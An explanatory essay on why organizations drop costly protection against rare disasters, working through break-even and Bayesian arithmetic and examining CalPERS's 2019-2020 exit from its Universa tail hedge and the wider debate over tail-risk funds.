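# Why organizations abandon safety spending whose payoff only appears in rare catastrophes

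## What negative carry is, and what a quiet year proves

Many organizations spend money every year on protection against rare disasters. A pension fund buys contracts that gain value in a market crash, a refinery replaces pipes before they leak, a government raises its dikes, and an AI company assigns staff and computers to finding out whether a new model is dangerous. Investors use the term "negative carry" for the regular net cost of holding a position or a protection while nothing happens. Organizations sometimes cut or drop this spending after a run of calm years. It is hard to tell whether they are wrong, because protection that is worth its price can still look like waste in nearly every year.

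### The terms in one example

Suppose a pension fund holds $1 billion of shares and fears a crash that would cut their value by 40%. (All figures in this example are invented.) The fund can buy a put option, which Benefits Canada's *How to Hedge Against Tail Risk* describes as a contract giving its owner the right to sell at a specified price. The fund pays $3 million for a one-year option to sell its shares at 20% below today's price. This is the premium, which means whatever a buyer pays for protection over a period, whether to an insurer or as the running cost of a hedge. It equals 0.3% of the fund, or 30 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent).

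If shares rise, or fall by less than 20%, the option expires worthless and the fund loses $3 million. If the crash comes, the fund loses $400 million on its shares and collects $200 million on the option. An investment that loses a little in most periods and gains a lot in a crash is called a tail hedge, named after the far end, or tail, of the range of possible returns.

*Carry* (Koijen, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2018) defines carry as the return on an asset if its price stays the same, and splits every return into carry, the expected change in price and the unexpected change. Options often have negative carry by this definition, because they lose value as they near expiry. An investor can read carry off today's prices but needs a model to estimate the expected change in price, which for a put option includes the chance of a crash. Reasonable people disagree about the model. An investor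 therefore knows what a tail hedge costs but can only estimate its benefit, and negative carry alone does not make the hedge a bad purchase.

Much then depends on how the fund's board evaluates the option. Under line-item evaluation, the board judges the option by its own profit or loss, which is a $3 million loss in every year without a crash. Under whole-portfolio evaluation, it considers how the option affects the results and risk of everything the fund owns, including in a crash year, when the option halves a $400 million loss.

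### When protection pays, and how often it looks useless

Let a disaster have probability p in any one year and cost L when it happens. Protection that costs c a year removes a fraction r of that loss, on average. It saves p × r × L in an average year, so it pays when

c < p × r × L.

For the pension fund, L is $400 million and r is one half. The $3 million option pays for itself on average if the annual chance of the crash is above 1.5%. At p = 2%, it is worth $4 million a year, a third more than it costs.

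The formula treats a dollar lost in a crash like any other dollar, but a fund that would have to sell shares at the bottom of the market to pay its pensioners has good reason to pay more than the break-even price. The result also depends on whose losses are included in L. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) showed that people whose precautions also protect their neighbours underinvest in prevention if they cannot coordinate. Legal limits on liability can similarly reduce the L that an organization counts.

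A quiet year is one in which the disaster does not occur. If the yearly chance of disaster, p, stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Quiet years in a row | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 21% |

At p = 2%, the fund would pay $30 million over ten years for protection worth $40 million, and it would have an 82% chance of collecting nothing. Even after 34 years, the chance of having collected nothing would be about one half. If the true probability were 1%, the option would be overpriced by the break-even test, and the chance of collecting nothing in ten years would be 90%. A board looking back on a calm decade could therefore hardly tell whether the option had been a good purchase or a poor one.

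### What ten quiet years should change

Nobody knows p exactly, though, and quiet years provide some evidence about it. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so their estimate is 3%. The chance of ten quiet years is 90% if p is 1% and 60% if p is 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising odds in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of each value of p by the chance of ten quiet years under that value. Even odds become 90 to 60, which means a 60% chance that p is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 5%. The new estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%.

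A single quiet year lowers the estimate from 3% to 2.96%, and halving it takes about 47 quiet years in a row. After a quiet decade, the option's maximum value to the pension fund falls by about a seventh, from $6 million a year to $5.2 million. That justifies a modest cut in what the fund is willing to pay, but gives it no reason to drop an option that costs $3 million.

A larger cut can still be rational, for example when the buyer knew very little to begin with. In a common statistical model, prior knowledge counts as N years of earlier records, and n quiet years shrink the estimate to N/(N + n) of its starting value. The person with the two candidate probabilities behaves roughly as if N were 72. Someone whose knowledge is worth only ten years of records should halve the estimate after ten quiet years.

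Car insurers routinely make revisions of this kind. In a worked example in *Estimation of foreseeable and unforeseeable risks in motor insurance* (2019), a driver's fair premium falls by almost a third, from 0.88 to 0.60, after a first year without a claim. A claim-free fourth year lowers the premium by 12%, and a claim-free tenth year by 7%, because by then the insurer has a record to weigh it against. But a claim-free year is informative here because this driver averages one claim a year. A year without a one-in-fifty disaster gives hardly any information about the risk.

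The decision also depends on the option's price. At $5.5 million, the option would pass the break-even test with an estimate of 3% and fail with one of 2.6%, so a small revision can reverse a decision that was already close. A rise in the premium can also reverse it, even if the estimate doesn't change.

The buyer may also find a better alternative. In *Tail Risk Hedging*, the investment manager AQR, which runs trend-following funds, compares put options with trend following, a strategy that buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. AQR finds some truth in the common view that puts cost more and protect better, but prefers trend following. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) treats the two as parts of one allocation. Unlike a put, trend following has no contractual payout and can lose money in a sharp reversal, though it often works well in a long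 decline. An investor who replaces puts with trend following therefore changes the kind of protection as well as its cost.

Finally, the hazard itself may change. A refinery that closes its most dangerous unit can spend less on guarding against explosions, regardless of how many quiet years it has had. An aging plant may need to spend more, because its quiet years happened when it was newer and may be poor evidence of how safe it will be next year.

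### Compensation and prevention

Unlike the contract in the example so far, much safety spending does not pay cash. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished market insurance, which pays money after a loss, from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes it less likely. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (Ceci and Cretarola, 2025) gives reinforced riverbanks as an example of self-protection. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the terms self-insurance and self-protection to the security of countries.

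Authors draw the boundaries slightly differently. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues place both self-protection and self-insurance under prevention, while Ceci and Cretarola count a contingency reserve as self-insurance, although a reserve only pays for damage already done. For an organization deciding whether to keep paying, the useful distinction is between compensation and prevention. Insurance policies, put options and reserves compensate for a loss after it happens, while dikes, pipe replacement and fire-resistant walls prevent a loss or make it less likely or smaller.

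In a disaster year, a hedge pays visible cash, and one payout can end ten years of complaints. Successful prevention produces no visible event. A refinery that would have exploded without its new pipes has the same uneventful year as one that was never in danger. When prevention fails, people see the accident but not the others that the same programme stopped.

Suppose a maintenance programme halves the annual chance of an explosion from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an explosion is then 90% if the programme works and 82% if it does nothing. An executive who initially thought the programme was 50% likely to work should think it 53% likely after ten quiet years. Because the accident record helps so little, the evidence has to come from leading indicators, which are measures that change before an accident happens, such as the number of overdue inspections.

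Successful prevention also makes quiet years less informative about the hazard. Suppose the person who gives equal odds to annual hazards of 1% and 5% knows that a programme halves whichever figure is true. Ten quiet years under the programme should then lower their estimate of the unprotected hazard only from 3% to 2.8%. That estimate is the relevant one for anyone thinking of ending the programme, because the organization would then face the unprotected hazard.

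Caution has no clear effect on how much an organization should spend on prevention, although it is a reason to buy more insurance. Peter (2024) explains why in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of fifty years of research. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed that self-protection "does not redistribute income". An insurance payout moves money into the year of the loss, whereas spending on self-protection reduces wealth whether or not the loss occurs and doesn't change the size of the loss.

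In Peter's example, a person with 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to lower that chance to 35%. Average final wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. But paying lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, because the person can pay for prevention and still suffer the loss. Some cautious people will pay and others will refuse.

A 65% risk is much higher than that of a rare catastrophe. Peter reports later work showing that more risk-averse people do want more self-protection when the probability of loss is low enough, though the threshold depends on the preferences of the people compared and is hard to test. A particular dislike of very bad outcomes can make people want less of it. So an organization that declines to pay for prevention is not necessarily reckless, but the case for refusing looks weaker for rare disasters than for common ones.

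Money saved on compensation may not move into prevention either. According to Ceci and Cretarola's summary of Ehrlich and Becker, when market insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to limit the size of a loss, so self-insurance is a substitute for market insurance. They may do less to lower the probability of a loss, so self-protection can be a complement. Ceci and Cretarola also cite a model with a different measure of risk in which prevention never falls as insurance becomes more expensive, so theory does not settle whether more expensive insurance reduces self-protection.

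### Three explanations for dropping protection

One explanation for why organizations drop protection after a calm period is that people take quiet years as much stronger evidence of safety than they are. Research on individuals supports this. According to *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, people buy much less insurance against rare, severe events than against likelier, milder ones, and some research suggests that they often confuse a low probability with zero. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, adds that people judge probability by how easily examples come to mind, which would make a risk seem smaller as the last disaster recedes.

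None of this necessarily applies to a company with actuaries and engineers. According to the meta-analysis, the effort of finding out about premiums, coverage and odds can also reduce demand. Mistaken learning is most plausible as an explanation when spending falls after a calm period and recovers after a disaster, even though prices and hazards have hardly changed.

Incentives could produce the same cuts even if managers judge the risk correctly. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays four years in a post has a 92% chance of leaving before it happens. Cancelling a programme that costs $3 million a year improves the accounts by $12 million over those four years, and a successor will probably face the consequences. If this explanation is right, we would expect to find internal warnings, annual cost targets and bonuses tied to short-term results. We would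 also expect protection to last longer where the same people answer for the eventual loss.

Or the protection may simply cost too much. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The decline of the variance risk premium*, find that options on share indexes historically had sharply negative returns. They also had negative alphas, alpha being the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain. Over the past 15 years those alphas have become indistinguishable from zero. The complaint that options are overpriced was therefore strong for earlier decades and is much weaker for recent ones. (A put option can have zero alpha and still lose money on average, since it is a bet against shares and shares tend to rise.)

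If an organization is justified in dropping a protection, there should be evidence that it compared the price with the expected benefit, explained what would replace the protection, and had a reason that made sense before anyone knew what would happen next. Neither a crash soon afterward nor another calm decade proves whether the decision was right. Judging it by either is outcome bias, which means grading a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

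## CalPERS drops its crash hedge, 2016 to 2020

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest pension fund in the United States, had closed the larger of its two tail hedges by January 2020. When share prices crashed in March, it missed a payout of more than $1 billion. Ben Meng, the chief investment officer who ended the hedge, said he would have made the same decision even if he had known the crash was coming.

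### Growth under one investment chief, exit under the next

CalPERS reported a 23% loss over twelve months during the 2008 financial crisis. In a committee transcript from CalPERS (2019), a staff member recalls that the fund was unsure at the time whether it could meet its commitments. The fund cut its risk and raised cash, so it missed part of the recovery.

In 2016 Ted Eliopoulos, CalPERS's chief investment officer, asked his staff to look for ways to protect the fund's shares from another crash. According to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives, the inspiration came from Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events. In August 2017 CalPERS hired Universa Investments, which Taleb advises, and LongTail Alpha. It also ran a few related strategies itself. Institutional Investor reported that staff planned to reassess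 the programme every three to six months, and that the programme passed an early test when markets fell in February 2018.

The investments quadrupled in size over two years. At its peak, Universa's hedge protected about $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in shares, and Eliopoulos planned to double the programme. Segal (2020), in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World*, reported that later increases would have brought the protected portion to about 10%.

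Eliopoulos left in late 2018, and Meng took over in January 2019. Meng doubted the value of tail hedging and ordered a review of the programme, as part of a wider effort to use fewer outside managers. That July, Kazemi and Toth of Wilshire Associates, which advised the fund's board, reviewed the unit that held the hedge. In *Trust Level Portfolio Management Program Review* (2019), they noted that the unit was examining all the fund's active risks, meaning its departures from its standard portfolio, and that staff intended to restructure the partnerships with outside firms. They added that Meng's changes had left some of the team unsure of its role.

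In August 2019 another Wilshire consultant, Andrew Junkin, pointed out to the investment committee that the fund had $200 million in tail hedges and that they were down 82%. He agreed that this looked awful, but compared the loss to an insurance premium and said the hedges might one day be up 1,000%. He said he wanted to mention it in advance because when that day came somebody would ask "why didn't we do more of this?"

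Several of Meng's subordinates also wanted to keep the hedges, arguing that the ten-year rise in share prices had to end eventually, but they failed to persuade him. CalPERS gave Universa notice in October, and the position was gone by January. LongTail persuaded Meng to wait longer, so its hedge lasted until 31 March.

Universa told its clients that its fund returned 3,612% that month. On 18 March a board member, Margaret Brown, asked Meng how the fund's "left-tail" investments were doing. Meng replied that such strategies should do well in a falling market and that most were performing as anticipated, according to the transcript, CalPERS's *March 18 2020 Board of Administration Open* (2020). He did not mention that the larger hedge no longer existed. Bloomberg reported its closure three weeks later.

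### What the hedge cost

CalPERS calculated that the two outside hedges reduced its return by 4 basis points, or about $140 million, in the year to June 2019. Management fees accounted for about $26 million of this. The rest came from the positions losing value in a calm market.

The $140 million is 0.04% of a $350 billion fund, 0.07% of the fund's stock holdings, and 2.8% of the $5 billion that Universa's hedge protected. The last figure is rough because the $140 million includes the cost of LongTail's hedge, whose size is not public, and because $5 billion is the peak of a programme that had been growing. The 82% loss that Junkin pointed out is larger still because it is measured against the money in the hedge itself.

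A board can use the 0.04% figure to see how much a hedge has hurt the pension fund. The 2.8% figure is more useful for judging whether the protection is fairly priced or what more of it would cost. At that rate, covering all the fund's shares would have cost $5.6 billion a year, or 1.6% of the fund, which was trying to earn 7%. The 82% figure is of little use for either purpose, since an option that expires worthless always loses its whole price.

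Sources disagree even on how much the hedge cost the whole fund. Wilshire Associates' *Executive Summary of Performance for California Public Employees’ Retirement System* (2019) puts it at 3.1 basis points, Institutional Investor at about 5 and Meng at 7. Seven basis points of the fund would be about $250 million. But $140 million is 7 basis points of the fund's stock holdings, so the figures may differ because they were calculated on different totals, although Meng said he was speaking of the total fund.

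Meng and Universa disagreed more about the cost of the protection. Meng put the expected cost at 3% to 5% a year. In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*, Universa's chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, put it at 1% to 1.5%. Both figures are percentages of the assets protected, but they cover different hedges. Meng was describing options-based hedges in general, based on the fund's experience. Yarckin was giving the annualized cost of Universa's hedge alone from August 2017 to January 2020. That longer period included the market fall of February 2018, when the hedge may have earned back some of its cost.

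Meng argued that the hedge's cost of 3% to 5% would consume about half or more of the 6% to 7% that CalPERS expected to earn on its shares. That expected return is an average over good and bad years, so the comparison is fair only if the cost is too. But he said that the fund had to pay the premium "regardless of market conditions", which suggests that he meant the cost in a year without a crash. If so, his figure leaves out the payouts, and the hedge's average cost was lower.

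Universa's hedge would have paid roughly $1 billion in March 2020 on about $5 billion of protected shares. The table shows how often a payout of that size would have to come for the hedge to break even at each estimated price. The lowest estimate comes from Dean Curnutt, whose firm, Macro Risk Advisors, devises such strategies for institutions. He said that this kind of hedge can cost $5 million a year for each $1 billion protected.

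| Estimate | Yearly cost, as a share of the amount protected | Yearly cost on $5 billion | Payout needed once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curnutt | 0.5% | $25 million | 40 years |
| Universa | 1% to 1.5% | $50 million to $75 million | 13 to 20 years |
| CalPERS's results, year to June 2019 | 2.8% | $140 million | 7 years |
| Meng | 3% to 5% | $150 million to $250 million | 4 to 7 years |

Eliopoulos had wanted protection against crashes like those of 1987, 2001 and 2008, which happened roughly once a decade. At that rate, a $1 billion payout is worth $100 million a year, so the hedge was worth buying at Universa's price but not at Meng's. However, three crashes are too few to establish a rate, and the hedge may pay much less in a slow decline than in a sudden one.

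### A hedge without its own benchmark

People familiar with the programme told Institutional Investor that CalPERS never gave the hedge its own benchmark, a standard return suited to its purpose. Instead, the fund compared it with its general benchmark, which gained about 7% in the year to June 2019, so the hedge was bound to fall short. According to the same people, CalPERS officials came to think of the hedge's cost as a sort of management fee, and one of them thought the programme had been dropped as part of a purge of inefficient outside managers.

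The fund's documents partly support this account. Wilshire Associates' report lists the hedge on its own line, with a loss of 82.1% and no benchmark, although most of the neighbouring lines have one. But a note on the same page estimates the effect on the total fund at 0.031%, so board members had both figures.

How CalPERS classified the hedge may have mattered more. Baggesen's slides (2018), *Trust Level Portfolio Management Annual Program Review*, link it to the fund's first priority, limiting severe losses, but also list it among the outside partners, alongside firms that CalPERS had hired to steady or increase its returns. A year later, Kazemi and Toth found that the unit's strategies had reduced the fund's return by 9 basis points relative to its benchmark, mainly because of these partnerships. The hedge had lost money in a calm year, as expected, but in these accounts it looked like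 another outside investment that had failed to beat the market.

Karyn Williams, a former chief investment officer at an insurer, told Segal that a tail hedge is a separate line item and looks like a drag on performance for most of its life. Other ways of reducing risk also cost money, but nobody has to report that cost on a separate line. CalPERS sold about $15 billion of shares in 2016 because it feared a fall. The S&P 500 index of large American companies returned about 37% over the life of Universa's hedge. At that rate, the shares would have gained more than $5 billion, before subtracting whatever the fund earned on the proceeds, while the hedges cost a small fraction of that amount.

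Institutional Investor's *CalPERS CIO Called Out By Ex Head of Tail Risk Program* describes a letter to clients by Ronald Lagnado, who had led the programme at CalPERS and then joined Universa. In it, he argued that investors should judge a hedge by how fast it lets the entire portfolio grow. Universa's model portfolio, with 3.33% in its hedge and the rest in the S&P 500, grew by 11.5% a year from March 2008 to March 2020, against 7.9% for the index. That figure comes from the firm selling the hedge, and it describes a hypothetical portfolio over a period that starts just before one major crash and ends during another.

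CalPERS's hedge was not clearly worthwhile when judged by its effect on the whole portfolio, because it was too small to hurt the fund much in calm years or help it much in a crash. At one point in the crash the fund was down $67 billion, and a payout of $1 billion would have covered about 1.5% of that. If the programme had grown to cover 10% of the fund's shares, as Eliopoulos's team had planned, the same rate of payout would have brought in about $4 billion, or 6% of the fall.

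### Meng's defence and Taleb's reply

Meng gave his fullest explanation for dropping the hedge to the investment committee on 20 April 2020. According to CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), he said that the hedge cost too much, that it could not grow large enough to matter and that the fund had better alternatives. He also cited research that argued against such hedges for large long-term investors. That research is part of a wider dispute about the hedges' price.

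The argument about scale is well supported. Meng doubted that the options market could supply protection for more than $10 billion of shares, or 5% of the shares CalPERS owned. In August 2019, well before the crash, Junkin had told the committee that some hedges were impossible for a fund with about $180 billion of shares to protect. But a limit on size reduces a hedge's cost along with its benefit. The limit is a reason to expect little from the hedge, and perhaps to spend little staff time on it, but a small hedge can still be worth its price.

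The alternatives included two allocations that the board had approved in December 2017: 15% of the fund to factor-weighted shares, which lean towards less volatile companies, and 10% to long-term US government bonds. Meng said that these two holdings spared the fund more than $11 billion of losses between 21 February and 23 March 2020. He added that CalPERS now kept much better track of its cash, so it no longer needed a payout in a crisis to meet its obligations. In August 2019 staff had reported some evidence for this, a fall in the fund's exposure through securities lending from almost $40 billion before the 2008 crash to about $15 billion.

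Taleb replied that, by his rough estimate, the alternatives had cost the fund about $30 billion in earlier years before they saved it $11 billion, which he called "not a great trade". But Wilshire Associates' figures show that the alternatives were well ahead in one part of that period, the year to June 2019. The factor-weighted shares returned 13.4%, against 5.1% for the fund's ordinary shares, and the government bonds returned 10.5%. Meng put the benefit at roughly $2 billion.

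Taleb's criticism fits the first half of 2019 better, when share prices rose quickly. Ordinary shares returned 16.3%, factor-weighted shares 15.4% and government bonds 9.4%, so the two alternatives fell about $3 billion behind ordinary shares. But the alternatives were worth $92 billion in June 2019, so they would have had to trail by about a third to match Taleb's estimate of $30 billion. He may have been counting other bonds or a longer period, but his estimate looks far too high for the investments Meng named.

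Taleb made a better argument in Institutional Investor's *CalPERS’ Abandoned Tail Hedge Starts a War of Words*, saying that a fund this large should have as many different hedges as it can find. CalPERS had held both the alternatives and the options since mid-2018, so it could have kept Universa without giving up any of the $11 billion. The decision in 2019 was whether a possible further $1 billion was worth its premium, but Henry Jones, a committee member, compared the $11 billion with the missed $1 billion as though the fund had had to choose between them. Meng said that better cash management had removed the need for the payout. That is a good reason not to pay extra for money that arrives in a crisis, but the $1 billion would still have had value.

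Meng also said that if he had known the pandemic was coming, he would still have ended the hedge and bet directly against shares, because that would have been cheaper. He was probably right, but this is no argument against the hedge, because CalPERS bought the options to protect itself without knowing when a crash would come.

### Judging the decision without the crash

In his first statement to Institutional Investor, Meng rightly warned against "resulting bias", another name for outcome bias. If the crash had come five years later, CalPERS would first have saved about $700 million at the 2018–19 rate, and few people would have called the exit a blunder.

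CalPERS decided to drop both hedges, but exiting LongTail's took about three months longer, so the fund still held it when the market fell and collected the gains. One person told Bloomberg that the hedge earned several hundred million dollars, while Institutional Investor put the final distribution at about $150 million to $175 million. The difference is unexplained, though a final distribution could leave out earlier payments.

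Meng broke his own rule against judging decisions by their results when he told the committee that the recent fall had proven the alternatives to be better. Under that rule, the crash cannot be used to judge either his exit from the hedge or the alternatives.

Some of the evidence about what was known in 2019 favours him. The alternatives were already in place, the limit on scale was real, and the committee had discussed preparing for a market fall at length in June 2019. At the April 2020 meeting, Tom Toth of Wilshire called his rationale reasonable. Another member, Jason Perez, had phoned the board's consultants and asked them to judge the exit without hindsight. According to CalPERS's *April 20 2020 Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), they told Perez that the exit was prudent.

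Other evidence is less favourable to Meng. He explained the decision publicly only after the crash, when he compared the premium with the expected return on shares but did not estimate how much the hedge would pay out or how often. Segal reported that Meng never discussed the strategy, or his decision to drop it, with anyone at Universa. Segal's unnamed sources also claimed that Meng never understood tail hedging, but some of the hedge's defenders had a business interest in saying so.

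Meng was preparing for a crash, which suggests that the long calm had not persuaded him that one was unlikely. He may have thought the hedge overpriced, a defensible view given his own estimate of its cost. Eliopoulos's departure explains the timing better than anything that happened in the market. The programme grew for as long as Eliopoulos, its sponsor, was in charge, and CalPERS gave notice about nine months after Meng replaced him. The staff who still supported the programme could not overrule Meng.

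The hedge also had weak formal protection. The board had voted for the factor-weighted shares and the government bonds, but Meng called the options an "experiment", and the investment staff could end them under authority the board had delegated, without having to make the case in a public vote.

Yarckin, who sells these hedges, sees a wider incentive problem. He told Segal that investment chiefs are rewarded for beating benchmarks and manage other people's money, which is why most of Universa's clients are wealthy families. Segal added that most chiefs do not stay long enough to see a tail hedge pay off. Eliopoulos had left before the crash, and Meng stepped down in August 2020. But saving 4 basis points a year could hardly have improved Meng's results, so personal gain is a weak explanation for this cut.

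After the criticism, board members asked for earlier notice of sensitive decisions, and chief executive Marcie Frost said staff were working on a better process. If CalPERS had published its estimates of the hedge's cost and likely payout in October 2019, outsiders could have used them to judge the exit before the crash five months later.

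## Tail-risk funds after 2008, and whether leaving them was a mistake

CalPERS came late to tail hedging. Many other investors had started soon after the 2008 crisis through tail-risk funds, which use clients' money to buy put options and other positions that gain in a crash. Some left within a few years, after steady losses. Whether they were right to leave depends largely on whether the protection was overpriced, and most of the investment firms that argue about this sell either tail hedges or an alternative.

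### Who left and who stayed

Unigestion, a Swiss investment firm, set up a tail-risk product after the crisis began and closed it in 2010 as markets rallied. It considered relaunching the product in 2012 but decided against it. "If you are a long-term investor, it just never makes you money," its head of hedge funds, Nicolas Rousselet, said in a 2013 report in Carrier Management.

The same report describes a larger retreat from Capula, a European hedge fund firm whose Tail Risk Fund had shrunk by about $1.1 billion, or close to half, since mid-2012. The fund's loss of a little over 14% in 2012 would explain only about $350 million of that drop, so clients probably withdrew most of the rest. Pine River Capital's tail-risk fund also shrank, from $300 million to $200 million, but its 36% loss in 2012 was enough to account for the whole decline.

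An investor who bought tail-risk funds in September 2011 would have lost 55% by September 2017, according to CBOE Eurekahedge data cited in Fox Business' *A Decade After Crisis, Investors Have Stopped Hunting for Black Swans*. That is about 12% a year, although measuring from the funds' peak makes the loss look as large as possible. An investor with 3% of a portfolio in these funds would have lost roughly 0.4% of the portfolio a year.

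Other figures show growth. PIMCO, a large American investment manager, had about $10 billion in tail-risk products in 2009 and $50 billion in 2013. Capula's fund grew from $1.4 billion after the withdrawals to $3.7 billion by 2017, despite losing money in most of those years. Fox Business also reported that money was still flowing into tail-risk funds overall, though many of the surviving funds had switched to cheaper protection against smaller and more common market falls.

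These figures show that some investors left, but not that investors as a group abandoned crash protection. A PIMCO specialist said the market's size was hard to estimate because the strategies varied so much. "Assets" can also mean different things. Universa, which ran CalPERS's larger hedge, counts the stock market exposure its clients want to protect, which is far more than the money it holds. The academic research that the rival firms cite measures what protection costs and how well it works, with little on who buys it or gives it up.

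Price put some investors off buying protection at all. In an Allianz Global Investors survey of 735 institutions, two-thirds said tail risk had become a bigger worry since the financial crisis. Only 27% hedged against it, according to PLANADVISER's *Institutions Not Prepared for Tail Risk*, and 56% thought hedging cost too much.

### Why puts usually cost more than they return

An option's price depends heavily on volatility, which measures how much share prices swing. Implied volatility is the level of future volatility that would justify the option's price, and realized volatility is the level that actually follows. The gap between them is called the volatility risk premium. From 1990 to 2018, implied volatility on the S&P 500 averaged 19.3% and realized volatility 15.1%, according to Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium*. The price of an option near the current share price is roughly proportional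 to implied volatility, so buyers of these options paid about a quarter more than realized volatility justified.

Sellers can charge this premium because they lose most when nearly everyone else is losing too. Buyers of puts also bet against shares, which rise in most years. Alpha Architect reports that Campbell Harvey, Sandy Rattray and Otto Van Hemert calculated that continually buying puts lost 7.4% a year relative to cash from 1985 to 2018. The puts did gain in all eight of the period's large falls in share prices.

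An investor who finds that too expensive can simply own fewer shares. MSCI's *Did hedging tail risk pay off?* (2020) simulated both choices:

| Portfolio | Average return | Worst fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 8.3% | 50.6% |
| Shares plus puts that pay after a 20% fall | 6.3% | 46.7% |
| 70% shares, 30% cash | 6.1% | 38.0% |
| 70% shares, 30% US government bonds | 8.2% | 33.9% |

Cash gave nearly the same return as the puts, and its largest fall was much smaller. The bonds did better still, but they are an unreliable substitute for puts because shares and bonds can fall together when inflation rises, as they did in 2022.

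Simulations like this can understate what a skilled buyer would earn. Newfound Research (2020) points out that many studies assume the buyer holds every option until it expires, when it pays only for the fall that has happened. An investor who sells earlier, during a panic, can also profit from other people's fear of a further fall. The simulation is still a good argument for leaving a simple put-buying programme, provided the investor also cuts the risk the puts covered.

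### AQR's case for trend following

AQR, which runs trend-following funds, argued against buying puts well before most of the losses on them. In *Chasing Your Own Tail (Risk)*, Berger, Nielsen and Villalon (2011) told investors who had rushed to buy insurance after 2008 that it would probably cost more than it paid out. They recommended spreading risk more evenly, holding less volatile shares and using strategies such as trend following, or reducing total exposure if none of these was possible. AQR later calculated that tail-risk strategies needed the S&P 500 to fall 20% in one day at least once a decade to break even. The last such fall was in October 1987.

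AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) argues that a short crash followed by a quick recovery does little harm to someone saving for decades, whereas a decline lasting a year or more can keep them from reaching their goal. Puts are badly suited to long declines because the investor has to keep replacing them, and they become more expensive as the market falls. Trend-following funds can bet against falling markets without paying an option premium, and they have made money on average over the long run.

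Trend-following funds can be too slow to protect investors in a sudden crash. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* shows mathematically that puts protect immediately against a sudden jump in prices, while trend following helps only if a decline lasts long enough for the strategy to change direction. Goodall (2025), in *Trend-following and long-short quality*, writes that trend followers did badly in the brief shocks of March 2023 and August 2024. This admission carries some weight because Goodall works for Man AHL, which sells trend-following funds. AQR itself acknowledges that a short crash can cause real trouble for an investor who needs cash during it.

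### Universa's case for compound growth

Like Lagnado, Universa's founder Mark Spitznagel judges a hedge by the growth of the whole portfolio. A hedge can pass that test even if it loses money on average.

Suppose that shares gain 12% in nine years out of ten and lose 40% in the tenth. Their average yearly return is 6.8%, but they grow by only 5.2% a year, because a portfolio that has lost 40% must gain 67% to recover. Suppose also that an investor spends 3% of the portfolio each year on a hedge that expires worthless in the calm years and pays nine times its price, or 27% of the portfolio, in the crash year. The investor gets back nine premiums for every ten paid, so the hedge returns −10% a year on average.

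| | Shares only | 97% shares, 3% hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Calm year | +12% | +8.6% |
| Crash year | −40% | −14.8% |
| Average yearly return | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Compound growth per year | 5.2% | 6.0% |

The hedge lowers the average return but raises growth, because its payout arrives when the portfolio is smallest and each dollar makes the most difference to the recovery. If the premium is a fraction c of the portfolio and the payout stays at 27%, growth rises as long as

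(1.12 × (1 − c))⁹ × (0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.27) > 1.12⁹ × 0.6.

The hedge leaves growth unchanged when its yearly cost, c, is about 3.8% of the portfolio. The average payout is only 2.7% of the portfolio a year, so the investor can overpay by about 40% before the hedge reduces growth. But that limit depends heavily on how often crashes come. With one crash every twenty years, it drops to about 1.9%, and the 3% hedge would cut growth from 8.6% a year to 7.3%.

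Spitznagel (2017), in *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal*, ran a similar test on twenty years of actual S&P 500 returns, two of them crash years. The imaginary hedge gained 900% in each crash year and lost everything in the other eighteen, for an average return of zero. Putting 3% of the portfolio in it raised the portfolio's growth by 0.67 percentage points a year. *Those Wonderful Tenbaggers* (Spitznagel, 2017) found that such a hedge could return an average of about −20% a year without reducing growth over the past 10, 20 or 100 years, and about −30% for the last ten years alone.

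The arithmetic is sound, but AQR objects that available puts cost more than this limit or pay less in a crash. Spitznagel partly agrees, warning that an unskilled imitator would probably have too little margin for error. The argument therefore depends on Universa's results, and most of the published data on them comes from the firm.

Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* explains that Universa's famous return for March 2020 was calculated on the capital needed to hold its positions that month, leaving out the premiums clients had paid in earlier years. Universa's Brandon Yarckin gave an example in which $5 million protecting $1 billion of shares grows to $205 million. Someone who had heard the firm's sales pitch said the protection costs about 1.7% of the protected portfolio a year, which would be $17 million in Yarckin's example. The $200 million profit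 would cover about twelve years of protection at that rate.

Universa also told clients that a portfolio with 2% in its hedge and 98% in the S&P 500 had grown by 11.8% a year over 15 years, compared with 9.6% for the index alone. The calculation assumes that the client tops up the hedge after losses and moves the hedge's gains into shares every quarter, which takes discipline that many investors lack. The hedges differ from client to client. Boaz Weinstein, who runs a competing tail hedge, accused Universa of presenting its returns misleadingly.

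Investors who left tail-risk funds other than Universa's did not necessarily give up comparable gains. In March 2020, during one of the sharpest crashes on record, the S&P 500 lost 12.4%. Universa calculated that a portfolio with 3.33% in its own hedge would have gained 0.4%, while one with the same share in an index of tail-risk funds would have lost 11.4%, only one percentage point less than the S&P 500, according to Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night* (2020).

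### One River's claim of a positive return

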